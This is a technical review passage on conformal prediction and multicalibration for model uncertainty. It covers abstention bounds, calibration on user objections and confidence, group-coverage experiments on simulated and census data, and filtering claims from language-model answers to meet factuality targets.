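A set with one member avoids the ranking problem, but 90% coverage overall does not make its answer 90% certain. Suppose 1,000 questions have these results:

| Prediction set | Questions | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 600 | 80 | 86.7% |
| Several answers | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

The sets meet their coverage target, but 13.3% of the single-answer sets are wrong. That share could have reached 16.7% if all 100 misses had fallen on single-answer sets. This maximum rises as the number of single-answer sets falls. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an extreme example with two classes. If 90% of the sets contain both classes and the other 10% contain only the wrong one, coverage is 90% but all the single-answer sets are wrong.

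With two classes, a set that contains both can't miss, so every miss falls on a smaller set. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) demonstrates the resulting high error rate and offers a method that controls it as new cases arrive. With more classes, the problem may not appear. In Mehrtens and colleagues' tests on images of seven skin conditions, single-answer sets were right more often than the target rate. They attribute this to the model's confidence scores, because conformal prediction doesn't control accuracy at a particular set size. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes single-answer sets more common but guarantees only marginal coverage.

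Someone who wants reliable single answers can instead bound the error rate among accepted answers directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) does this in four steps.

1. Fix K candidate cutoffs for the model's uncertainty score before looking at the calibration results.
2. For each cutoff, count the calibration answers that it would accept, n, and the errors among them.
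3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, with a failure probability of δ/K.
4. Use the most permissive cutoff whose bound is at most α, or report that the target is unattainable if there is none.

A simple bound for step 3 is the observed error rate plus a margin of √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)). With K = 20, δ = 0.05 and 600 accepted answers, the margin is 7.1 percentage points, so a 10% target allows at most 17 errors, while an exact binomial bound allows 39. A cutoff that accepted the 600 single answers in the table would fail under either bound, because 80 of them are errors.

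Dividing δ by K accounts for the choice among K cutoffs. The pseudocode in Dong and Shinnou's paper tries every observed score as a cutoff without dividing δ, so their theorem does not cover it. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two approaches, using one threshold to decide which questions to answer and another to build prediction sets for them. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a guarantee on how many questions the system will answer.

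Actions raise the same problem as set sizes, because a policy can be safe on average even when one of its actions is unsafe. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires 90% coverage for each action, among the cases where the worst-case rule selects it. For the disputed question, this would limit the share of wrong answers among the answers the model keeps.

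The group "cases in which the model holds" is hard to handle because the prediction sets determine which cases belong to it, so changing a threshold changes its membership. Zhu and colleagues address this by fitting one threshold per action with pinball loss, extending the conditional calibration method of Gibbs and colleagues. Their equivalence between sets and policies is weaker than the one for marginal coverage. The best sets always yield a valid policy, but a policy chosen freely may do better. It could reserve a risky action for easy cases, whereas the worst-case rule might have to choose a safe default near the boundary.

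### Selective objections

Objections cause a similar problem for calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.9, and 900 are right. Users object to 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Undisputed | 810 | 40 | 95.3% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, and 0.9 is above both cutoffs for holding. But if the model holds on all 150 disputed answers, it is wrong on 60 of them, for a total loss of 240. If users are right whenever the model is wrong, the total loss would be 90 for always yielding and 75 for always checking.

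The objection is evidence, and Bayes' rule determines its weight:

odds after objection = odds before × (objection rate when right / objection rate when wrong).

Here the odds that the model is right fall from 9 to 9 × 0.1/0.6 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. Without the option to check, holding is worthwhile only if the odds stay above 4, which requires that users object to wrong answers less than 2.25 times as often as to right ones. If they objected to both equally often, the confidence should stay at 90%.

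We can fix this by computing a second confidence score with "the user objected" as a group. With enough data, multicalibration would lower the score for these answers from 0.9 to 0.6, and the model would check. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) apply the same principle to questions that a model passes to an expert. They remove these questions from the calibration data, which ensures that the prediction sets have the target coverage among the remaining questions.

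Grouping objections by the user's confidence can make the groups more informative. Suppose 100 of the 150 objections were hesitant and the model was right in 75 of them, while the other 50 were confident and the model was right in only 15. The model should check after a hesitant objection and yield after a confident one. The total loss is 50 + 15 = 65, compared with 75 for checking every time. These figures apply only while users object as they did in the calibration data. If people learn that a confident tone makes the model yield, they may use it more often when they are wrong.

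### Calibrating on the user's confidence

So far the model has made the decision, but often a person sees the model's confidence and decides whether to accept its answer, and that person may know things the model doesn't. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that the person may then be practically unable to find the best decisions using an ordinary calibrated score.

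They assume that a rational person is at least as willing to accept an answer when either confidence, the model's or their own, is higher. Suppose wrongly accepting an answer costs 4 and wrongly rejecting it costs 1, so that accepting is better when the answer is right with probability above 0.8. In this example, the four combinations of confidence are equally common:

| Model's confidence | Accuracy when the person's own confidence is low | Accuracy when it is high |
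|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 70% |

The model's score is calibrated, since accuracy averages 70% in the first row and 80% in the second. The person's confidence is also informative, since accuracy averages 70% when it is low and 80% when it is high. But the best policy accepts answers in exactly the two combinations with 90% accuracy. It accepts an answer when only the person's confidence is high, but rejects one when both confidences are high. The best policy has an average loss of 0.5 per question, while a person who is rational in this sense can do no better than 0.625. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist.

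They call a score aligned if, with a small fraction of exceptions, accuracy never falls by more than a tolerance α when the model's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. They prove that with an aligned score, some policy of the rational kind is close to the best possible. With the costs in the example, its shortfall is at most 7α. At α = 0.05 the shortfall can still be 0.35 per question, so the theorem is reassuring only when α is very small.

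A score is both aligned and calibrated with tolerance α if it is multicalibrated, in the sense of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, with tolerance α/2 on groups defined by the person's own level of confidence. In every group, accuracy is within α/2 of the score, so when the score rises, accuracy can fall by at most α. In the table, multicalibration would replace the model's scores with the accuracies in the four cells, and the person could then accept every answer with a score above 0.8.

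The person has to state a confidence before seeing the model's, because the score now depends on it. Each person has one level of confidence in a given answer, so the groups don't overlap and each can be calibrated separately. This still takes a lot of data. With three levels that each cover at least 20% of cases, ten bins, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the sample size in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's theorem is about 96,000, before an unspecified constant factor. They suspect that an algorithm designed for alignment alone would need less. The theory covers only yes/no outcomes and decisions, and their observational data on four tasks do not show whether aligning a score improves decisions on a given task.

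Hullman and colleagues recommend a similar approach, calibrating the score with respect to both the person's prediction and the model's. A few confidence levels capture only part of what a person knows, but they are much easier to collect than the underlying knowledge.

The corresponding groups for coverage are "the user objected" or, with more data, "the user objected confidently" and "the user objected hesitantly". Suppose the first prediction set for each of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example contains only the model's answer. Coverage is then 90%. If the model keeps its answer whenever the user's answer lies outside the set, it wrongly does so on 60 questions, which is 6% of all questions but 40% of the disputed ones.

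A second set with 90% coverage among disputed answers would reduce wrongful holds to about 15 out of 150. But more sets would contain both answers, so the model would check more often. If the disputed cases can't be told apart, all of the second sets have to contain both answers, and the model checks all 150. Using the two levels of confidence as groups would apply the 10% limit to confident and hesitant objections separately.

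Even 15 wrongful holds would be a quarter of the 60 cases in which the user was right. A separate threshold for the user's answer, as in Kandinsky conformal prediction, would limit wrongful holds to about 10% of those cases, or about six.

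## Simulations and census data

The theorems don't establish how well the methods work with a realistic amount of data or how much larger the prediction sets become. Researchers can study both with simulations and public datasets, where they know every group and correct answer. Such experiments can't show whether the groups were worth protecting or whether the predictions would improve anyone's decisions, because the researchers choose the groups and nobody acts on the predictions.

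### Noise that depends on the group

In the main simulation by Jung and colleagues, each case has 90 continuous features and ten yes/no features. Each yes/no feature defines two groups, so there are 20 groups and every case belongs to ten of them. The outcome is a linear function of the features plus random noise, and a "yes" on feature i adds i to the noise variance. In each of 50 runs, they fitted a linear model to 5,000 cases, calibrated on 15,000 and tested on 20,000, with a target coverage of 90%.

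The second experiment uses data from the 2018 American Community Survey to predict people's incomes, separately in each of the ten largest US states. It uses 60% of the data for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The groups are the two sexes and five of the survey's nine race codes. In both experiments, the nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted and the actual value.

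| Method | Group coverage in the simulation | Group coverage for incomes in California |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Too low in noisy groups, too high in quiet ones | Too low in some groups, too high in others |
| Most cautious threshold | Too high in nearly all groups | Much too high in some groups |
| BatchGCP | Almost exactly 90% | Almost exactly 90% |
| BatchMVP | Within about one point of 90% | Almost exactly 90% |

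The most cautious threshold also generally gave much larger sets on the census data. The simulation shows why it is wasteful when groups overlap heavily. Half of all cases have "yes" on feature ten, which puts them in the noisiest group, and they get that group's threshold. Another quarter have "no" on feature ten but "yes" on feature nine, and get the second-highest threshold. With plenty of data, only the noisiest group ends up with exactly 90% coverage.

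Jung and colleagues also measured coverage at each threshold, which BatchMVP is designed to control and BatchGCP is not. In the simulation, BatchGCP did nearly as well as BatchMVP. The simulation's design probably favours BatchGCP, because the noise variance is a sum of one term per feature, and BatchGCP's additive formula can closely approximate the right threshold. On the Californian data, BatchMVP had a lower error than BatchGCP. In the simulation, the two simpler methods had coverage far from 90% even for some group-threshold pairs with many cases.

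Neither experiment is a hard test for small groups. Each group in the simulation has about 7,500 calibration cases, and the census experiment leaves out the four race codes with the least data, where a guarantee would have been hardest to meet.

### Rounds needed in practice

BatchMVP averaged 46 rounds in the simulation and 11 on the Californian data. Its worst-case bound is 32 million rounds, even with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.001. Calibration took a few seconds.

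Even after so few rounds, the bound on the error for new cases is too loose to be useful. With 46 rounds, 15,000 calibration cases and the same ρ and ε, the bound on the average squared coverage error is above 100, although that error can't exceed 0.81 at a 90% target. The good coverage on test data is therefore a purely empirical finding.

### When ordinary training is enough for multicalibration

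In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether confidence scores need a group-wise correction at all. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets with yes/no outcomes. Five datasets were tables on subjects such as income, credit and mortgages, two contained text and two contained images. Each dataset had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups.

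They compared uncorrected models with two multicalibration algorithms, the original one by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family based on two-player games. They also tried older methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function from scores to observed frequencies. The next table gives the calibration error in the worst group, in a smoothed version, for a medical survey with about 10,000 cases:

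| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

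The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and neither multicalibration algorithm improved their worst group by a statistically significant amount. The other three were poorly calibrated and benefited. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the gain without using the groups.

The original algorithm gave the same result for all six models, probably because its best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none to train the model. Its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. Data held out for multicalibration can't also train the model, and Hansen and colleagues found this trade-off elsewhere in less extreme forms.

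The neural network was "already multicalibrated" only in a relative sense, since its calibration error was 0.024 overall but 0.086 in its worst group. Some of the difference may be sampling noise, because a small group's measured error is rarely zero even if its scores are perfectly calibrated. The experiment shows only that the available algorithms couldn't reliably reduce the remaining error, not that the error was harmless.

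Three of the other four tables gave similar results for well-calibrated models. On the fourth, the mortgage data, multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of the same three kinds of model by 0.03 to 0.07, but it also lowered the neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points. Multicalibration also helped in five of the six experiments with images and text. The largest reduction in error, from 0.07 to 0.02, was on medical images. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six, and on a classifier of toxic comments it beat both multicalibration algorithms, with an error of 0.032 against 0.043. The largest models had about 90 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

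There is a theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to bring a predictor close to multicalibration. As *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains, the original multicalibration algorithm lowers the squared loss but makes the predictor more complex. If a network is flexible enough to represent the corrected predictor, training it to minimise the loss should leave little to correct. Hansen and colleagues also found multicalibration algorithms very sensitive to their settings, and a full search took one to two hours for a single model on a typical table. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the repeated rounding of predictions to a grid. Hansen and colleagues advise trying a method such as isotonic regression first and checking the worst group, which seems sensible because it needs little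 computation.

### Whether the same holds for group coverage

In Jung and colleagues' simulation, the linear model has the correct form and plenty of training data, but split conformal prediction, which uses a single threshold, still covers noisy groups too rarely. Better predictions of the mean can't fix this, because the groups differ in how much outcomes vary around the mean.

The closer analogue would be a model trained with pinball loss to predict a quantile for each case. If its predictions were accurate, the same adjustment for everyone would suffice. Jung and colleagues' experiments don't test this, since their scores come from point predictions. The finding about multicalibration partly carries over to yes/no outcomes, where a calibrated probability determines the prediction set.

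### Shorter sets with the same group coverage

More than one choice of prediction sets can satisfy group coverage, so a method can look for smaller ones. In *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024) train a neural network to set the threshold for each case, minimising average set size subject to coverage in the listed groups. They tested it in a simulation with 20 overlapping groups defined by ten yes/no features, as in Jung and colleagues' design. Both their method and BatchGCP had nearly perfect coverage in every group. BatchGCP's intervals were about as long on average as those of split conformal prediction, while their method's intervals were much shorter and close to the best possible.

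The method saves length by letting coverage vary within the listed groups. A version of their introductory example shows how this works. Suppose half the cases have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have a standard deviation of 2, and only overall coverage must be 90%:

| Rule | Half-width, easy cases | Half-width, hard cases | Coverage, easy cases | Coverage, hard cases | Average half-width |
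|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 2.61 | 2.61 | 99.1% | 80.9% | 2.61 |
| Equal coverage | 1.64 | 3.29 | 90% | 90% | 2.47 |
| Shortest intervals | 1.89 | 2.95 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 2.42 |

Minimizing average length means extending intervals where each added unit of length captures the most outcomes, so easy cases are covered more often than hard ones. Making the hard cases a separate group would prevent this. Unequal coverage reduces average length by only 2% in this example, and someone with a hard case might reasonably object to it. Average length is therefore a poor way to compare two methods unless we also know how coverage varies within the groups.

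*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gains efficiency by changing the shape of the prediction sets. The paper considers outcomes with several components, such as a household's spending on housing and on health. Standard methods fix the set's shape before calibration and then only scale it up or down. The minimax method searches for the shape and size that minimise the largest weighted coverage error, so a box can become wider in one direction and narrower in another.

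With five groups and 1,500 calibration cases, the method's coverage was closer to 90% than that of split conformal prediction or conditional calibration, and its boxes were smaller. In a related test of coverage near each input, its sets had about 60% less volume than those of conditional calibration, and its lowest local coverage was 85.6%, compared with 84.0% for conditional calibration.

These comparisons have two limitations. First, the five groups don't overlap, so they don't test the method on overlapping groups. Its error bound grows with the number of distinct combinations of groups, which can reach 2ᴷ for K overlapping groups. Second, Bao and colleagues used a simplified version of conditional calibration because the full version took 10 to 100 times as long. The simplified version leaves the new case out of the regression and so loses the finite-sample guarantee.

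The minimax method can also use group information available for the calibration data but hidden at prediction time. Bao and colleagues tested this by predicting violent crime rates in US communities and measuring coverage with each community weighted by its share of a racial group. When the methods could use the racial composition of new communities, both the minimax method and conditional calibration reached the target coverage for all four groups. Without it, the minimax method had more balanced coverage than the others. It uses the remaining features to learn thresholds that compensate for differences between groups, which works best when those features predict group membership well.

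### Union and direct calibration in practice

Aldirawi and Guo tested what happens when some groups have few cases. In one simulation, each answer consisted of three yes/no labels, so there were eight candidate answers. Each label had a group containing the cases with a "yes" on that label, and a fourth group contained the cases with no "yes". With 100 calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, a single threshold missed 12.1% of the rarest group, the union of the groups' prediction sets missed 6.2%, and Mondrian prediction with eight separate cells missed 0.5%. But the Mondrian sets contained 6.30 of the eight answers on average, compared with 4.59 for the union, because some cells had too few cases for a finite threshold.

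They also compared the union with direct calibration, which calibrates the complete set that the user sees. In the three-grade disease model described earlier, with 6,400 cases and a target loss of 0.1, the union contained 2.87 grades on average and had a loss of 0.055 in its worst group. Direct calibration with a fitted offset gave sets of 2.74 grades and a loss of 0.088, closer to the target.

The advantage was larger in a simulation with three yes/no labels, where the loss counts the labels on which the correct answer differs from the nearest answer in the set. Direct calibration reduced set size by 17% without an offset and by 27% with one. These groups depended on the correct answer. When Aldirawi and Guo defined the groups by the input instead, the union and direct calibration without an offset produced sets of almost the same size, 1.321 and 1.325 answers. Fitting an offset increased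 the size under direct calibration to 1.688.

The ranking reversed on real data. Aldirawi and Guo used a classifier's scores for 2,428 retinal images, each with one of five grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The loss was the number of grades between the correct grade and the nearest one in the set, with a target of 0.1. With a single threshold, the average loss was 0.208 among patients with the two most severe grades. The union method reduced this to 0.036 and kept the loss below 0.06 in all four overlapping groups. Grade 3 could not be calibrated separately because it had only about 24 of the required 39 calibration cases.

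Over 200 random splits, the union contained 2.32 grades on average, compared with 2.52 for direct calibration without an offset. The severe cases pushed the common threshold almost to its maximum, which made the sets for healthy eyes unnecessarily large. Fitting an offset made the sets even larger because it used up calibration data. When only a quarter of the data remained for calibration, the severe group had too few cases in 98% of the splits. Direct calibration then included nearly all five grades for everyone, while the union included 3.77 on average.

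Aldirawi and Guo have not verified that the classifier's training data excluded these images, or that the images come from different patients. The results therefore describe this collection of images and may not predict performance on new patients.

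## Language-model experiments: removing claims to reach a factuality target

A prediction set can list grades for a retinal image because only five are possible, but the number of possible texts for a biography is practically unlimited. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore treats the answer itself as a description of a set. Its method, conformal factuality, removes low-confidence claims from a model's answer so that the remaining claims are all correct with a stated probability.

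### A vaguer answer is a larger set

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Suppose someone asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". This entails "Kentucky", so "Kentucky" is correct. Write y* for the reference and E(y) for the set of all texts that entail answer y. Then

y is correct exactly when y* ∈ E(y).

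A coverage guarantee for the set E(y) is therefore a correctness guarantee for the answer y. The set for "Kentucky" contains every more specific birthplace in the state, and the set for "the United States" is larger. An empty answer makes no claims, so every text entails it and its set contains every text. Removing claims enlarges the set, as raising the threshold does for a multiple-choice question. The set never has to be written out.

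### The algorithm on one answer

The method needs n past answers with checked claims.

1. Split each past answer into separate claims, and check each claim against a reference.
2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each past answer, find the lowest cut-off at which all claims scoring above it are true. This cut-off is the answer's nonconformity score.
4. Set the threshold from the n cut-offs, as in split conformal prediction.
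5. Split a new answer into claims, delete those that score at or below the threshold, and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose one answer about Lincoln contains four claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th president of the United States | 0.95 | Yes |
| He was born in Kentucky | 0.80 | Yes |
| He studied law at Harvard | 0.60 | No |
| He held a patent | 0.40 | Yes |

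A cut-off of 0.60 leaves the first two claims, which are both true. Any lower cut-off also keeps the false Harvard claim, so this answer's nonconformity score is 0.60. In general, the score is the confidence of the most confident false claim, and an answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value. Any cut-off that removes the Harvard claim also removes the patent claim, which is true but has a lower confidence score. How much true text the filter removes depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones.

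With 19 past answers and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest cut-off. If the threshold is 0.70 and the Lincoln answer is new, the user sees its claims about the presidency and the birthplace. At 0.85, only the presidency claim would remain, and at 0.50, the Harvard claim would also be included. By the usual ranking argument, the new answer's own safe cut-off is at or below the threshold 90% of the time.

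### Biographies, search queries and mathematics

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, with 50 prompts from each of three sources: requests for biographies, real Google queries from the NaturalQuestions dataset, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the surviving claims. Each claim's score was based on how many of five additional GPT-4 answers to the same prompt supported it. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd workers.

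| Prompts | Error-free before filtering | Error-free after filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| NaturalQuestions | Just over 75% | About 15 points more | About three quarters |
| MATH | About 75% | About 15 points more | About 90% |

With an 80% target for biographies, most answers lost about half of their claims, so the filter mostly shortened answers and did not just delete the hard ones. Sometimes little was left, as when an answer about a Colombian high jumper shrank to a suggestion to use a search engine. Asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, GPT-4 evaluated the middle term wrongly. The filter removed that step, which left a solution missing one term.

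Mohri and Hashimoto also split each set of 50 answers randomly in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average share of error-free answers closely matched the target, as expected, because random halves of a fixed pool are exchangeable. The amount of text kept is therefore more informative. The share of error-free answers varied across splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which shows that calibrating on 25 answers guarantees little about any one threshold.

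### What the stated rate means

Like marginal coverage, the guarantee averages over prompts, so answers about obscure people may contain errors more often than the stated rate suggests.

"True" here also means that a particular annotator judged the claim correct using a particular reference. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as errors, and a different rule would have produced a different threshold. Most later studies replaced human annotators with language models. The theorem also assumes that merging the claims neither adds nor drops any, but this isn't guaranteed when GPT-4 does the merging.

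An empty answer counts as correct, so a filter that deletes everything never makes an error. The guarantee also doesn't require the remaining text to answer the question. The filter might keep "adults can take this drug" and delete "except during pregnancy" if the model assigned lower confidence to the exception.

### Keeping more of the text

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. To guarantee with 90% probability that the answer contained no errors, the original method had to delete nearly all of the reply.

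Their first remedy is a better confidence score. They combine four scores, including the frequency score above and the model's own evaluation of each claim, and search for the weights that keep the most claims after calibration. The search uses the derivative of the threshold with respect to the weights. This derivative is easy to compute because, as in Gibbs and colleagues' conditional calibration, the fitted rule passes exactly through a few calibration scores, which determine the threshold.

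The search for a score has to maintain coverage within groups. In a simulation with numerical outcomes, tuning the score under a marginal guarantee alone sometimes gave shorter intervals, but coverage was extremely poor for the noisiest cases. Tuning it through conditional calibration kept coverage close to the target throughout.

Cherian and colleagues tested this on several thousand medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. At a 90% target, the combined score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the frequency score. Language models had written many of the reference answers, so claims often counted as correct because they agreed with another model's text.

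Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, change the filtering rule. In the original method, one confident false claim determines an answer's nonconformity score, however plausible the other claims are. Their rule adds claims in order from most to least likely to be true, as long as the product of their estimated probabilities stays at or above a threshold. For the Lincoln answer, the products are 0.95, 0.76, 0.46 and 0.18, so a threshold of 0.70 keeps two claims. If the probabilities were exact and the claims independent, the product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true.

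The product rule differs most from a single cut-off on long answers. If an answer has twenty claims, each with a probability of 0.95, a single cut-off keeps all twenty or none. The product rule with a threshold of 0.70 keeps six, because the product of the probabilities is 0.735 for six claims and 0.698 for seven. Conformal calibration sets the threshold, so the guarantee holds even if the probabilities are wrong or the claims depend on each other.

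Noh and colleagues also replace the single scoring model with a weighted average of three: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The models often disagreed about which claims were false, which is when averaging helps most. These are the shares of claims kept on two datasets, with older GPT models having written most of the answers:

| Dataset and target | One cut-off for all prompts | Cut-offs fitted by conditional calibration | Product rule with three models |
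|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical questions, 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies, 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies, 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |

All three methods came within about one percentage point of their targets overall. The first column is surprisingly low, given that Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of claims with the frequency score on the same collection of medical questions. The share of text kept seems to depend heavily on how researchers compute the confidence scores, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. The last column combines a new rule with better scores. Retention rose when Noh and colleagues replaced one scoring model with a simple average of several, and rose again when they optimised the weights, so part of the gain comes from the scores rather than the product rule.

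### Promising less when a prompt is hard

Another way to keep text is to lower the promise. Cherian and colleagues estimate, for each prompt, the highest probability of an error-free answer that still lets the filter keep 70% of the claims. They then fit the thresholds by conditional calibration, except that each case's pinball loss uses its own α. Setting the derivatives to zero now makes average coverage equal the average promised probability. With an indicator for every combination of a group G and a probability range I, the guarantee becomes

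P(no false claim | promise in I, prompt in G) = E[promise | promise in I, prompt in G].

Users get a shortened answer and a probability that it is free of errors, which is right on average within each group and range. Cherian and colleagues note that this guarantee closely resembles multicalibration. The main formal difference is that their guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, whereas multicalibration concerns a score that has already been fitted.

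For the shingles question, the method kept almost the whole reply, with a guaranteed factuality level of 63%. Across the medical questions, the guaranteed levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well, and the method kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers.

Noh and colleagues object that a guarantee whose level varies is unsuitable for high-stakes uses that need a fixed low error rate. When they set the adaptive method to keep about as much of the biographies as their own method did, 72% of its answers were error-free, compared with 90% for their method. This doesn't show that the adaptive method's guarantee failed, because the guaranteed level was lower. But a 63% guarantee, even if it holds, is of little use to someone who needs 90%.

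A designer can also relax the target to allow some false claims. In a second experiment, Cherian and colleagues used 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia passages. The confidence scores separated true claims from false ones less well than they had for the medical questions, so the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography. Allowing none would have meant removing too much text or accepting too weak a guarantee.

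### Uneven reliability across topics

Cherian and colleagues grouped the people in the same biographies by the number of views their Wikipedia page received in one month, from under 100 to over a million. With one cut-off for everyone, the error rate varied with popularity, which an average over prompts can hide. Conditional calibration brought the error rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

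Conditional calibration depends on how well its features describe the groups. Noh and colleagues consider a linear rule too simple for groups defined by meaning, such as whether a medical question asks for information, an interpretation or advice on what to do, so they use Mondrian calibration instead. At an 80% target, coverage in these three groups was 79% to 80% with Mondrian calibration and 76% to 85% with the version of conditional calibration they tested. They didn't give that version the three groups as features, so the comparison mostly shows the value of specifying the groups of interest.

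In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) address the case where nobody has labelled the groups. They represent each prompt by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings, and train a small neural network to predict a safe cut-off from it. On separate calibration data, they divide each answer's actual safe cut-off by the predicted one and take the conformal quantile of these ratios. The cut-off for a new prompt is the network's prediction multiplied by this quantile.

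The proof covers only the marginal guarantee, so coverage within topics depends on how well the network predicts. In the main test, three small open models each wrote 300 texts in each of eight categories. For Gemma-3 12B, with a target of 80%, coverage was as follows:

| Category | One cut-off for all | Cut-off predicted from the prompt | Separate cut-off per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
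| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Average gap from target, all eight categories | 6.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

The predicted cut-offs did nearly as well as separate calibration, even though they didn't use the categories. But their results varied more between random splits, probably because part of the data had to be used to train the network. GPT-4o labelled the claims. A human check of 40 of them found good agreement, and most disagreements were over true claims that GPT-4o had marked false.

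The texts were hardly usable after filtering. The adaptive method removed 79% to 89% of Gemma's claims, depending on the category, and left fewer than five claims per text on average. About four fifths of the correct claims were lost. A single cut-off removed about as many claims. Adapting the cut-off changes how many claims each topic loses, but removing fewer overall requires a more accurate model or better confidence scores.

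None of these methods protects against a change in the kind of prompt. Noh and colleagues calibrated on medical questions with mostly factual answers and tested on questions where the model was more likely to invent things. At an 80% target, coverage fell to between 65% and 77% in the three groups they examined. Resampling the calibration data to resemble the new questions brought coverage to between 75% and 84%.

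### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Judging claims separately works for a biography, where a birthplace and a profession are largely independent. In a mathematical solution, a filter might delete the equation in step 2 but keep step 3, which begins "setting these equal" and depends on that equation. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it.

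GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. For each cut-off, the filter deletes the steps with confidence below it, then every step that relies on a deleted one. This gives a short series of candidate solutions, from the empty one to the complete one, and split conformal prediction picks the cut-off as before. If a step with a confidence of 0.80 depends on one with 0.40, a cut-off of 0.70 now removes both. A step's score can also take account of the steps derived from it, because high-confidence conclusions make a premise more credible.

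The lower bound on coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the graphs, provided that annotators judge the candidate solutions correctly. Poor graphs make the filter delete more. Annotators can save work by assuming that the graphs are right and checking each step once. Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated on such labels for the MATH answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study, then tested the results against direct judgments of whole solutions. Coverage stayed within the theoretical bounds. The filter kept close to 80% of the steps at 90% coverage and nearly 90% of them at 85% coverage. The original filter fell short of its target under the stricter definition.

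They also had the model complete the filtered solutions, to see whether coherent fragments are more useful. Without any fragment, its error rate was 28%:

| α used for filtering | Error rate after completing coherent fragments | Error rate after completing separately filtered claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 19% |

The coherent fragments were clearly better to build on, but by themselves they often did not reach a solution. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter.

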